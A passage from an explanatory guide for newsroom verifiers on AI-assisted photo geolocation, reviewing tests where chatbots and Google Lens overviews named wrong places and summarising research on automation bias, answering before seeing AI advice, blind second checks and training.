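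ChatGPT produced a more believable version of this in Full Fact's 2026 trial. Its answer was that the video of the Glasgow fire matched footage an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, and it named the street in Tel Aviv. A verifier could have checked this by looking for the outlet's post, but the date and street name might have made that seem unnecessary.

Even a working link may not support the answer. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack* describes an AI summary in Google Lens that called a fake image a still from a BBC news report. The summary linked to a BBC article that confirmed the attack had happened, but not that the image was genuine. The verifier has to find the image itself on the linked page, as with the Haaretz article.

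Agreement between results can be misleading with both reverse image search and AI models, but copying is easier to detect in reverse image search results because a verifier can sort the pages by date and compare their captions. In Full Fact's trial, Grok and ChatGPT both placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, and Grok and two Gemini models mistook a gas explosion in Russia for a fire in Belfast. The models may have drawn on the same false posts or made the same visual mistake, and a verifier can't tell which from the answers alone.

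A third possibility is that the models in that trial relied more on the words of the social media posts than on the pictures, which would help explain why they agreed. OpenAI objected that the prompts had contained links to the posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said its website debunked the same claims consistently. The trial illustrates false agreement well, but it is a poor guide to how often verifiers will encounter it.

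Reverse image search and chatbots also signal confidence differently. A search results page gives no percentage, so users may rely instead on a result's high position or a caption that keeps reappearing. A chatbot can give a confidence figure, and Li and colleagues' experiment with members of the public showed that people tend to take such figures at face value. More work by the tool isn't a dependable sign of accuracy either, as Columbia Journalism Review found that switching on "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking" produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones.

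Reverse image search and chatbots also make different kinds of errors. A search mostly repeats mistakes people have already made in captions, or pairs a picture with an unrelated page. A chatbot can repeat existing mistakes too, but it can also make new ones. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a photo of a house damaged in the 2023 Morocco earthquake for one from the war in Ukraine. A description along the lines of "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fitted both that photo and one from Kharkiv. An engine that matched the pictures directly would have been less likely to confuse them.

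NPR (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini an image that supposedly showed the war between Israel and Iran. Both correctly replied that it came from somewhere else, but then tied it to the wrong military operations. A verifier who has just seen the tool reject a false caption might be more inclined to believe the explanation it offers instead.

When a reverse image search finds nothing, the verifier can see that it has failed, whereas AI tools rarely decline to name a place. An empty result can still mislead. GPT-5 wrongly classified a Reuters photographer's picture from Gaza as AI-generated because "a thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets. A person could make the same mistake after one unsuccessful search.

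### When search results include AI answers

Search companies have begun to merge reverse image search with AI-generated answers. Google's help page now lists AI overviews, which are short generated summaries, first among the results an image search can return. An earlier version listed only objects in the image, similar images and websites.

When reverse image search includes AI overviews, a copied caption can reappear as an AI suggestion. For Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), fact-checkers ran searches on stills from misleading videos they had already investigated. For at least ten clips, the overviews missed that the footage was inauthentic or the overviews made other false claims, and four repeated captions that Full Fact had debunked. One described a crowd on Dover Beach in England, but the video appears to show a beach in Goa,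 India.

Google said its visual search had found posts containing both the picture and the false claim, and the overview had drawn on them. If so, the original error was an ordinary search error, but the verifier sees a plain statement about Dover at the top of the page instead of a list of accounts making the claim. The overviews also changed when the fact-checkers repeated identical searches, so a colleague who reruns the search may never see the suggestion that misled the first person. Full Fact doesn't say how many clips it tried in total, so these results can't be used to calculate an error rate.

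Google's AI Mode goes further by combining Lens and image search with the Gemini model, according to Google's *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually*. Chatbots, meanwhile, have begun to return search results. In Columbia Journalism Review's test, GPT-5 sometimes gave links to pages containing the exact image, apparently after a reverse image search. Verifiers may therefore get an AI location suggestion from Google Lens without asking for one, or a link to a page from a chatbot.

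### The 2024 experiment

One controlled study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* by Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir, compared people who used a search engine for geolocation with people who used a chatbot. Neither group could submit the picture to their tool. The researchers recruited 60 people on a university campus, with an average age of 25, and randomly assigned each to Microsoft's Bing search engine or to Bing Chat, a chatbot powered by ChatGPT. Everyone played six rounds of a game like GeoGuessr, with two minutes per round to explore a Street View scene, look things up on a second screen and place a pin on a world map.

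The researchers told participants not to use image-based search. Bing Chat could respond only to the text they typed, such as a street name or a description of some trees. The researchers excluded five people who never used their assigned tool.

| | Bing search | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 29 | 26 |
| Average score per round (maximum 5,000) | 3,189 | 2,725 |
| Median score | 4,712 | 3,637.5 |
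| Queries per round | 1.98 | 1.04 |
| Words per query | 4.19 | 6.06 |
| Queries phrased as questions | 17% | 73% |

After accounting for differences between the rounds, the search group scored about 500 points higher. If the tools were equally useful, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Each person contributed six scores, which tend to be alike, and the analysis doesn't appear to account for this, so the true figure is probably higher and the evidence weaker. The groups did about equally well in the first four rounds, and most of the difference came from the last two, when both struggled.

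The search group typically began with about three words and added more as they went. The chatbot group wrote full questions and rephrased them when an answer didn't help. Wazzan and colleagues describe the chatbot group's search sessions as shorter, but they measured length in queries, not minutes.

More than half of the chatbot group said that wording their questions was difficult, compared with only a few in the search group. Foreign languages also caused trouble. When someone typed "patas para arriba location", Bing Chat replied in Spanish that the phrase describes a disordered or confusing situation, but gave no location. Bing Chat also asked for clarification about a "Stockland building", which Bing search found in Sydney within the first few results.

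The most revealing clue was the name of a gas company, Camuzzi Gas del Sur. Bing Chat correctly replied that the company distributes gas in Argentina, but this only identified the country. A Bing search showed a map of Ushuaia, a city in the far south of Argentina, which solved the round.

Links to sources make an answer safer only if people follow them, and none of the participants used the "Learn more" links in Bing Chat's answers. The participants had only two minutes and nothing to lose by being wrong, so this doesn't show that verifiers would ignore such links.

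The scores are out of date. Current models accept photos directly, and the best of them often find the right area, so the result is not a good reason for a newsroom to think that a search engine beats a chatbot today.

The study by Wazzan and colleagues also doesn't measure anchoring. The researchers didn't plant wrong locations or ask for a first guess before people used the tool. The tools also differed in what they returned, how they displayed it, how quickly they replied and how people queried them, and any of these differences could have affected the scores. A low score could mean that someone trusted a wrong answer, or that they received no useful answer and guessed. In most of the failures the researchers describe, the chatbot offered no location that could have anchored anyone.

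### The same wrong place from three sources

To find out whether AI suggestions are especially hard to resist, researchers would have to give verifiers the same wrong place from different sources. For the beach photo, one verifier would read an AI answer naming Scheveningen, another would find a search result captioned "Scheveningen", a third would get a message from a colleague who thinks it looks like Scheveningen, and a fourth would get no suggestion. No published study seems to have done this.

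Each verifier could receive suggestions from all the sources across a set of photos, with at most one suggestion per photo. The researchers would rotate the sources so each photo appeared with every source equally often. Otherwise the AI might seem more persuasive only because it came with the harder photos. Every source would also need to be right equally often, or verifiers would learn during the test which one to distrust.

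The search result is the hardest to prepare, because a photo that has never been online has no genuine matches. Researchers could build the results page themselves. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) used this method, showing people imitation Google pages of ten results with a false one planted among the top three. For geolocation, the planted result would also need to link to a page where a verifier could find grounds for doubt.

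Researchers would have to decide how much the sources may differ besides their labels. If all three give the same sentence and only the label changes, the test measures how far people trust AI, search engines and colleagues. If each source keeps its usual form, with the chatbot giving reasons and the search result offering a page, the test is closer to real work but can't separate the effect of the label from that of the format. Running both versions would help, and researchers could add an AI overview above the search results as a fourth source.

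*Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), an experiment on judging posts in a mock social media feed, gave some people a badge for correct answers and others a badge for using reverse image search. A test of anchoring should reward only accuracy, because rewarding people for using a particular tool would change how much they check.

Suppose 10% of verifiers wrongly choose Scheveningen without any suggestion, 25% after a colleague's tip, 30% after a search result and 35% after an AI answer. The tip would add 15 percentage points, the search result 20 and the AI answer 25. Of the AI answer's 25 points, 15 would come from hearing any suggestion and 10 from hearing it from AI rather than a colleague. In a study that compared AI only with no suggestion, all 25 would appear to be caused by AI.

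To have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference, researchers would need about 330 answers to wrong suggestions from each source, or roughly 165 verifiers if each saw two wrong suggestions per source. They could also ask verifiers for a first guess on some photos before showing the suggestion. If people abandoned wrong AI suggestions more readily than their own wrong guesses, the novice who settled on Colorado would be a better example of the problem than the chatbot user.

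## Arranging the work so that the suggestion does not lead

A newsroom can decide when a verifier sees the location a chatbot suggests and what they must do before accepting it. Researchers have tested several such arrangements with radiologists, firearms and fingerprint examiners, and members of the public judging meals, faces and moles, but apparently not with verifiers locating photos. The results therefore show how the arrangements change people's response to a suggestion, but not how many wrong locations a newsroom would avoid by using them.

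### Answering before asking

A verifier can write down the photo's clues and a first answer before opening the chatbot, then compare its suggestion with their own observations. Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing because they make people think about a problem before they can rely on advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photos of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was correct for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The rest faced one of the three kinds of forcing: they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, press a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

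When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing groups. The forcing groups found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong suggestions. The three kinds of forcing worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the suggestion is better than simply waiting for it. Participants also found the forcing versions more complex to use.

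Choosing an ingredient from a list of about ten is much easier than searching a coastline, and the participants had little at stake. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to professional work, in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray, and the other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it.

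The AI put a red triangle beside every finding that it rated at least 60% likely. Reaching that threshold made radiologists about 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding if they saw the AI's results from the start, and 11 points more likely if they had given their own answer first. The order made almost no difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully anyway.

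The benefit came with a cost. The table covers findings on which experts usually agree, so the correct answer is most reliable.

| | Saw AI at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, these small gaps could be due to chance. Those who answered first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted, although the AI was more accurate than they were overall.

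### Whether people change their minds in the right cases

Having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion is most useful if it helps them reject wrong suggestions while still accepting right ones. Two experiments with members of the public gave opposite results on whether it does.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to judge whether each of 15 skin images showed it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photos showed the same face. In both experiments, participants answered, saw that the AI disagreed, and answered again. The percentages below come from the papers' reported counts and rates.

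| Task | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing faces | 59% | 16% |
| Judging skin images | about 52% | 53% |

People comparing faces mostly changed their minds when they should have, but people judging skin images switched about half the time, whether the AI was right or wrong. This is probably because most participants were good at comparing faces, while their first answers about the skin images were right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

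In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found something similar among volunteers who check videos of mouse brains for blocked blood vessels. The most skilled volunteers could generally tell when to follow the AI. For volunteers about as accurate as the AI, its advice sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

This suggests that verifiers' own first answers protect them only to the extent that they can interpret the photo. Someone who knows what Dutch dunes look like has a reason to resist a bad suggestion, but a guess of "Portugal?" because the light looks southern gives little reason to resist one.

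Cao and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty would help. One group of participants saw no confidence figure, a second saw a percentage, and a third saw a percentage that the researchers had adjusted to match the AI's real accuracy. A fourth group saw a frequency, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and be right about 51 of those 72.

Only the people who saw frequencies switched more often when the AI was more confident, but they still switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 for people who saw no figure. These numbers are too small to rank the displays, but no display clearly reduced over-reliance. One reason is that the AI could be wrong with high confidence. It called one cancer benign with 94% raw confidence, although 86% of participants had identified the cancer correctly on their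 own.

A newsroom could use the frequency format only if it had kept records, such as how often a tool's suggestions for street scenes had been correct to within 1 km. The percentage a chatbot gives for its own suggestion can't replace those records.

### Seeing the suggestion on request, or only on disagreement

Kokje and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments on when to show people an AI's advice about pairs of faces. Each experiment had about 80 participants, and the AI was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

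In one experiment, some people saw the AI's verdict with every pair, while others saw it only if they asked. Those who had to ask did so on about 27% of pairs, and they followed the verdict more often than people who saw it automatically. When they didn't ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but made more of their own. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups.

In another experiment, everyone saw the verdict and could also ask for the AI's similarity score for the faces. Those who asked then followed the verdict less, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide, and for a score when they already doubt the verdict. A verifier who asks a chatbot how sure it is may likewise already doubt its answer.

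In the remaining experiment, participants saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their first answer. A newsroom could copy this by having a colleague run the photo through the AI and speak up only if the AI's answer differs from the verifier's.

| Per 1,000 face pairs | Verdict always shown | Shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person ended up agreeing | 21 | 28 |
| AI right, person ended up disagreeing | 56 | 40 |

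Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In this experiment, however, the totals showed the opposite. When people saw a contradiction, they accepted only 9 wrong verdicts per 1,000 pairs. But in another 19 cases, they had made the same mistake as the AI, so no warning appeared.

A verifier and an AI tool choosing among thousands of towns will rarely agree by chance, unlike two people choosing between "same" and "different", who will often make the same mistake. But the verifier and the tool are working from the same beach and Ferris wheel, so they may both mistake the place for the same famous resort. In the skin experiment, the AI agreed with people in 375 cases, and they changed their answer in only 6, although both were wrong in 64 of those 375. When people kept an answer the AI agreed with, their confidence rose by about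 14 points out of 100.

A newsroom that uses this method therefore has to check agreements as thoroughly as disagreements. That removes much of the time it would save.

### Asking for rival places

A verifier can also ask the AI for several candidate places and for evidence against each. The verifier then has to choose between places instead of confirming one, which draws attention to the features that distinguish them. These features are much stronger evidence than features the places share, as the earlier probability example showed.

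A ranked list of possible places is, by itself, weak protection against automation bias. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with a similar setup. People saw a criminal's face and three possible matches, each with a confidence score that the researchers had assigned at random. The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people, and 74% identified one of the three as the criminal, although none of them was.

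Professionals also find matches that aren't there. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared samples from a known gun with four bullets it had not fired. On the three harder comparisons, about 19% of the answers were false matches and nearly half were "inconclusive". Some examiners who made false matches had treated a lack of differences as positive agreement. A verifier makes the same mistake by taking a blurry satellite image that doesn't rule a town out as a sign that the town is right.

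When the AI lists candidate places, the verifier must be free to reject them all and should add at least one that the AI didn't name, though each extra place takes several minutes to examine. The verifier should also hide any confidence scores until they have compared the places. Asking the AI for counterevidence takes little effort, but its objections may be as unreliable as its reasons, so the verifier needs to check each one against the photo.

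### A second verifier who sees only the photo

Forensic scientists have spent years trying to stop an expected answer from shaping what examiners see. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Comparing fingerprints or bullets is much like the last stage of geolocation, when a verifier compares a photo with satellite images and decides by eye whether they show the same place.

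One remedy is linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the crime scene evidence before seeing anything from a suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved toward this sequence partly because circular reasoning had contributed to its false identification of a man named Mayfield. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners first record the distinctive features of the evidence, then document any changes they make after seeing the suspect's sample. An expanded version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, orders all the information so that the most objective and least biasing comes first.

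For a photo, that order would be the image, then other footage of the event, then the caption and the AI suggestion. The verifier would keep the original notes and add timestamped changes. If "wheel among dunes" became "wheel possibly on pier" a minute after the chatbot named Scheveningen, an editor could see the change and when it was made.

The same principle applies to the colleague who checks the work. Scurich and Albright argue that a second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion tends to reinforce errors, and that laboratories should abandon this kind of check. Scientific American describes how such a check made matters worse in Rhode Island, where examiners wrongly concluded that the same gun had fired two cartridge cases. They had focused on a few marks that lined up and overlooked that one case had rounded corners where the other had square ones.

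*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of real firearms casework, compared reviewers who knew the first examiner's conclusion with blind reviewers, who did not. The odds of disagreeing with the first examiner about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high for blind reviewers. For example, if informed reviewers disagreed in 5% of cases, blind reviewers would disagree in about 21%. This shows that the blind reviewers were more independent, but it doesn't show that they were right more often.

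Even an independent colleague will miss some errors. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners sometimes failed to recognise that two prints came from the same finger. The researchers estimated that an independent second examiner would repeat 19% of these mistakes. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they repeated about 30%. A verifier working alone might therefore benefit from checking a photo again later, though a check by a colleague would be better.

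Those percentages don't apply to photo verification, because the fingerprint errors were missed matches and verifiers worry mainly about false matches. Scurich and Albright also say researchers still urgently need to establish how well blind checks work. Verifiers have one advantage over fingerprint examiners, because they can look for new evidence, such as a street-level picture from another year.

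In a newsroom, a blind check means sending a colleague the photo without the caption, the AI's answer or a file name that gives away the place. The colleague shouldn't put the photo into the same AI tool, since it may well name the same wrong town. If finding the place from scratch would take too long, the first verifier can prepare a line-up of unlabelled satellite images from several towns, and the colleague decides which image, if any, fits the photo. Forensic scientists use similar line-ups, mixing the suspect's sample with decoys. A line-up takes less time than a full search but tests only the final match, and it fails if the right town isn't included.

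### When answering first does harm

People can also anchor on their own first answer, as the GeoGuessr novice seems to have done with the guess of Colorado. The veterinary radiologists also kept nearly all their first diagnoses. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which the AI contradicted someone's first answer. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of adopting the AI's answer were 42% lower, even after the researchers accounted for which answer was right. If people at one confidence level switched half the time, those one level higher would switch about 37% of the time.

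Verifiers can reduce this risk by writing down a less specific conclusion. A note such as "North Sea coast, town unknown, wheel stands behind dunes" gives them something to test a suggestion against without committing them to a town. Noting what would change their mind also helps. This approach seems sensible, but none of these experiments compared it with naming a single place.

A more practical objection is that answering first may take too much time. The radiologists who answered first took about as long on average as the other group, around 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a difference of a minute. Studying a photo without help may also take far longer than studying an X-ray. But Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on AI under time pressure, so verifiers may need the safeguard most during breaking news.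 Two minutes of notes and a blind check by a colleague working in parallel would preserve much of the safeguard's benefit. If there isn't time even for that, the newsroom can publish only the region it has confirmed.

The most serious objection is that people may reject a better answer than their own. The radiologists' results give a rough idea of when this matters. Answering first cost them about 2 correct answers per 100 when the AI was right and saved about 4 per 100 when it was wrong. At those rates, it improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time:

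$$4w > 2(1 - w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Here *w* is the share of suggestions that are wrong. The estimates are shaky and come from another task, but the reasoning applies to photos. Even the best model in Anthropic's large test missed by more than 1 km far more often than that, so a verifier who needs the exact spot has good reason to answer before seeing the suggestion. Leading models name the right country far more often, so a verifier who only needs the country has more to lose by resisting their suggestions. A newsroom might also accept some loss of accuracy, because printing a wrong location does more harm than failing to find one.

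Asking the AI first is reasonable when the verifier doesn't know which part of the world to search. They should then treat the answer as a search area and look for a clue that supports the region and that the AI didn't mention. They should work out the town, street and camera position by comparing the photo with maps and other images.

Postma and Ramalho found no model that was foolproof, so the verifier should also limit how long they search the suggested region. If they find no match after half an hour, they should reconsider the region instead of settling for the closest lookalike.

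### One photo from start to finish

The beach photo from Noordwijk can show how these steps fit together. The photo and the wrong suggestion of Scheveningen are real, but the verifier, the colleague and the minutes are hypothetical.

| Minutes | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Study the photo without AI | Sandy beach, large hotel, Ferris wheel behind dunes; probably the Dutch coast, town unknown |
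| 5–8 | Ask the AI for a place, rivals and evidence against each | Scheveningen first, then Zandvoort and Katwijk |
| 8–10 | Add rivals from a map | Noordwijk joins the list |
| 10–18 | Test Scheveningen | The wheel is on a pier and no seafront hotel fits; rejected |
| 18–30 | Test the other towns | The hotel and dunes fit only Noordwijk |
| 30–36 | Work out the camera position | A short stretch of beach in front of the hotel |
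| 5–30, in parallel | Colleague searches without knowing any suggested town | Noordwijk |
| 36–40 | Compare answers and write the statement | Town and hotel confirmed |

In the first five minutes, the verifier records the wheel's position, before any town's name can influence how they see it. A reverse image search during this time finds no copies of the photo. The first answer is only "probably the Dutch coast", because nothing in the picture identifies a town.

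The AI then names Scheveningen, which fits the notes except for one detail. The notes place the wheel behind dunes, but satellite images, checked at about minute 12, show Scheveningen's wheel on a pier. This mismatch should be the first sign that the suggestion is wrong.

It isn't yet a reason to reject the town, because operators can move a Ferris wheel. The verifier therefore checks features that can't move, comparing the hotel's roofline, rows of balconies and distance from the dunes with those of buildings along Scheveningen's seafront. No building matches, so the verifier rules out the town by minute 18.

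Asking more AI tools would have been a poor substitute for this test. In GIJN's account of the 2025 tests, two versions of GPT-5 placed the photo in France, and only Google's AI Mode named Noordwijk. A verifier who went with the most common answer could easily have chosen Scheveningen.

The Noordwijk hotel has to pass the same test. The verifier compares it with street-level pictures and looks for mismatches as well as matches, then checks Zandvoort and Katwijk for a similar building. If Noordwijk had not been on the list, every candidate should have failed, and the verifier would have had to search the rest of the coast.

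To find the camera position, the verifier looks for objects that line up in the photo. If the corner of the hotel appears directly in front of a chimney farther inland, the camera must have been on the line through both on the map. A second pair of objects gives another line, and the camera was where the two cross. When the lines meet at a narrow angle, a small error moves the crossing point a long way, so the verifier marks a stretch of beach instead of a single point.

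The colleague's answer is the second chance to catch the mistake. If the verifier had explained away the pier and settled on Scheveningen, the colleague's "Noordwijk" at minute 30 would have shown that they disagreed before anything was published. If both had chosen Scheveningen, only the rule that nobody confirms a town until the hotel itself matches could still have caught the mistake.

The sequence takes 40 minutes from start to finish and 65 minutes of combined working time. A verifier who accepted Scheveningen after a quick look at its seafront might have finished in ten minutes.

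Each part of the published statement should be only as precise as the evidence supports. Here it could say that the photo shows a hotel in Noordwijk, seen from the beach, and that the camera faced inland from somewhere within a stretch of about 100 metres. It should add that the verifier matched the hotel and dunes to satellite and street-level images, that a colleague independently identified the same town, and that neither established when the photo was taken.

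## Training verifiers and measuring whether it works

Training could improve verifiers' geolocation skills, teach them what a particular AI tool gets wrong, give them practice at catching wrong suggestions, or simply warn them about automation bias. No published trial seems to have tested any of these on people locating photos with AI. The available experiments used other tasks, mostly with students or members of the public, and they give more support to practice than to warnings.

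BECID's survey respondents wanted more training in geolocation, and BECID suggests using real investigations and teaching beginners separately. But no one appears to have published results showing whether a newsroom or investigator course reduced over-reliance on AI.

### Practising on a tool's mistakes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". However, in experiments by Manzey's group in Berlin, training reduced some of the errors without eliminating them.

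Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students manage a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The students first learned to diagnose faults by hand, then worked with an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis for each fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid got the first fault wrong. At the end of the session, it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

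Of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 students who had received only the warning (about 20%). The benefit may not have lasted long, though.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half an hour of work) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
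| 20 (two hours of work) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the difference came from the students who worked for half an hour. The numbers are too small to show that the effect faded, but it is unclear whether it would last even an afternoon.

The simulator also showed students when they had ordered the wrong repair, because the alarm stayed red. Verifiers don't normally get such feedback when they accept the wrong town, so training has to reveal the true location afterwards.

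Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other 5 had, but 4 of them seemed to have taken in little of what they saw. A newsroom rule that verifiers must open the satellite view wouldn't prevent the second kind of error, but asking them to write down what they see there might.

Practice also seems to help mainly with the type of error people have practised on. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar simulation with 24 students and warned all of them about failures. Half also practised with an aid that failed to announce two of ten faults. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of this group missed it too, compared with 80% of the students who had only been warned. The groups did about equally well on the second missed fault, presumably because the students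 who had only been warned had learned from the first to watch for such misses.

The aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice had reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Every group had received a warning, so the experiment can't show that the warning was useless, but the warning clearly wasn't enough. This suggests that verifiers should practice with both AI suggestions that name the wrong place and lists that leave out the right one.

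### Teaching what a tool gets wrong

A lesson on a tool's weaknesses is more specific than a warning that AI makes mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a brief session taught people that a model might perform differently on different data. The session reduced their over-reliance on the model when the data was unlike its training data.

An equivalent lesson for verifiers would show a tool's real answers next to the true locations. Verifiers would see that the tool finds the region more often than the street, confuses similar seaside towns, and may repeat a false caption. The lesson should also cover what the tool does well, because participants in Li and colleagues' experiment who learned that an AI was overconfident also accepted fewer of its correct answers.

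What verifiers learn about a model in training can go out of date when the model changes, as it would have when GPT-5 replaced a model that had done better in Bellingcat's tests.

### Knowing about AI and being good at the task

People's reliance on AI may not fall steadily as their general knowledge of it grows. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these, they answered, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as fully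 tested.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after an AI recommendation an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, while those who know more recognize its limits.

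That would be a reason to worry about a one-hour introduction to AI, but the evidence is weak. Participants weren't randomly assigned to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. Three quarters of participants also scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 16% estimate depends on relatively few people. And changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, since the AI was often right.

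People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Everyone had the same practice, so this difference shows that people who were good at the task relied less on the AI, not that practice made people rely on it less.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The two groups had almost the same rates of not following correct advice, at 44.4% and 45.1%.

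Each percentage is a share of all the trials, whether the AI was right or wrong, so these aren't misuse or disuse rates. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores, they estimated a misuse rate of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The 44% and 45% figures are harder to interpret. The AI was right in about half the trials, so these figures probably include many people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer.

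Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets followed less wrong advice. But the cadets also averaged 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, and took the survey three years later. This comparison can't separate the effect of their training from the other differences, even after some adjustment.

People who are good at a task can still over-rely on AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors answered 66.0% of questions incorrectly when they saw a wrong AI label, compared with 75.5% for people recruited through Prolific. People who saw no AI suggestions made fewer errors on these questions, so the wrong labels probably caused some of the mistakes.

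Teaching people a skill can also fail to change how much they rely on AI. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one a person was likely to make. These explanations could improve people's own decisions, but people who saw them followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw ordinary explanations. Similarly, people could finish a geolocation course better at locating photos but still accept the wrong town when a chatbot suggests it.

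### A month of checking news with a chatbot

Using AI every day might itself teach people to verify, or it might weaken the skills they have. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied this at the MIT Media Lab with 67 members of the public. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether news headlines paired with images were real or AI-generated fakes.

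In each session, participants judged four pairs alone, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged them again. The chatbot, which used GPT-4o and Google search, tried to change the minds of participants who were wrong. Finally, participants judged new pairs without the chatbot.

People were an average of 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new pairs without help at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the decline came from failing to spot fakes.

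This fall is measured from the unaided test at the end of the first session, after people had already used the chatbot, and not from before the study started, as MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it. Some of the fall may reflect tiredness or temporary dependence right after using the chatbot. The unaided test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, and accuracy there fell by 6.8 points. That smaller drop could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The study gives good evidence that people didn't learn to spot fakes, but only weak evidence that they lost an existing skill.

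The study had no group that did the same sessions without AI, so accuracy could have fallen because the fakes in the last session were harder or because people had become bored. It used only 49 headline-image pairs, and 38 of the 105 people recruited dropped out or failed attention checks. Before the sessions began, the researchers also removed the pairs that their AI system misclassified, so participants had little chance to practise catching its mistakes. Judging whether a picture is real also differs from finding where it was taken.

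About a quarter of participants came to believe that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, although the group as a whole showed no improvement. A newsroom evaluating a course should therefore test verifiers instead of relying on feedback forms that ask whether they found it useful.

### Asking questions or giving answers

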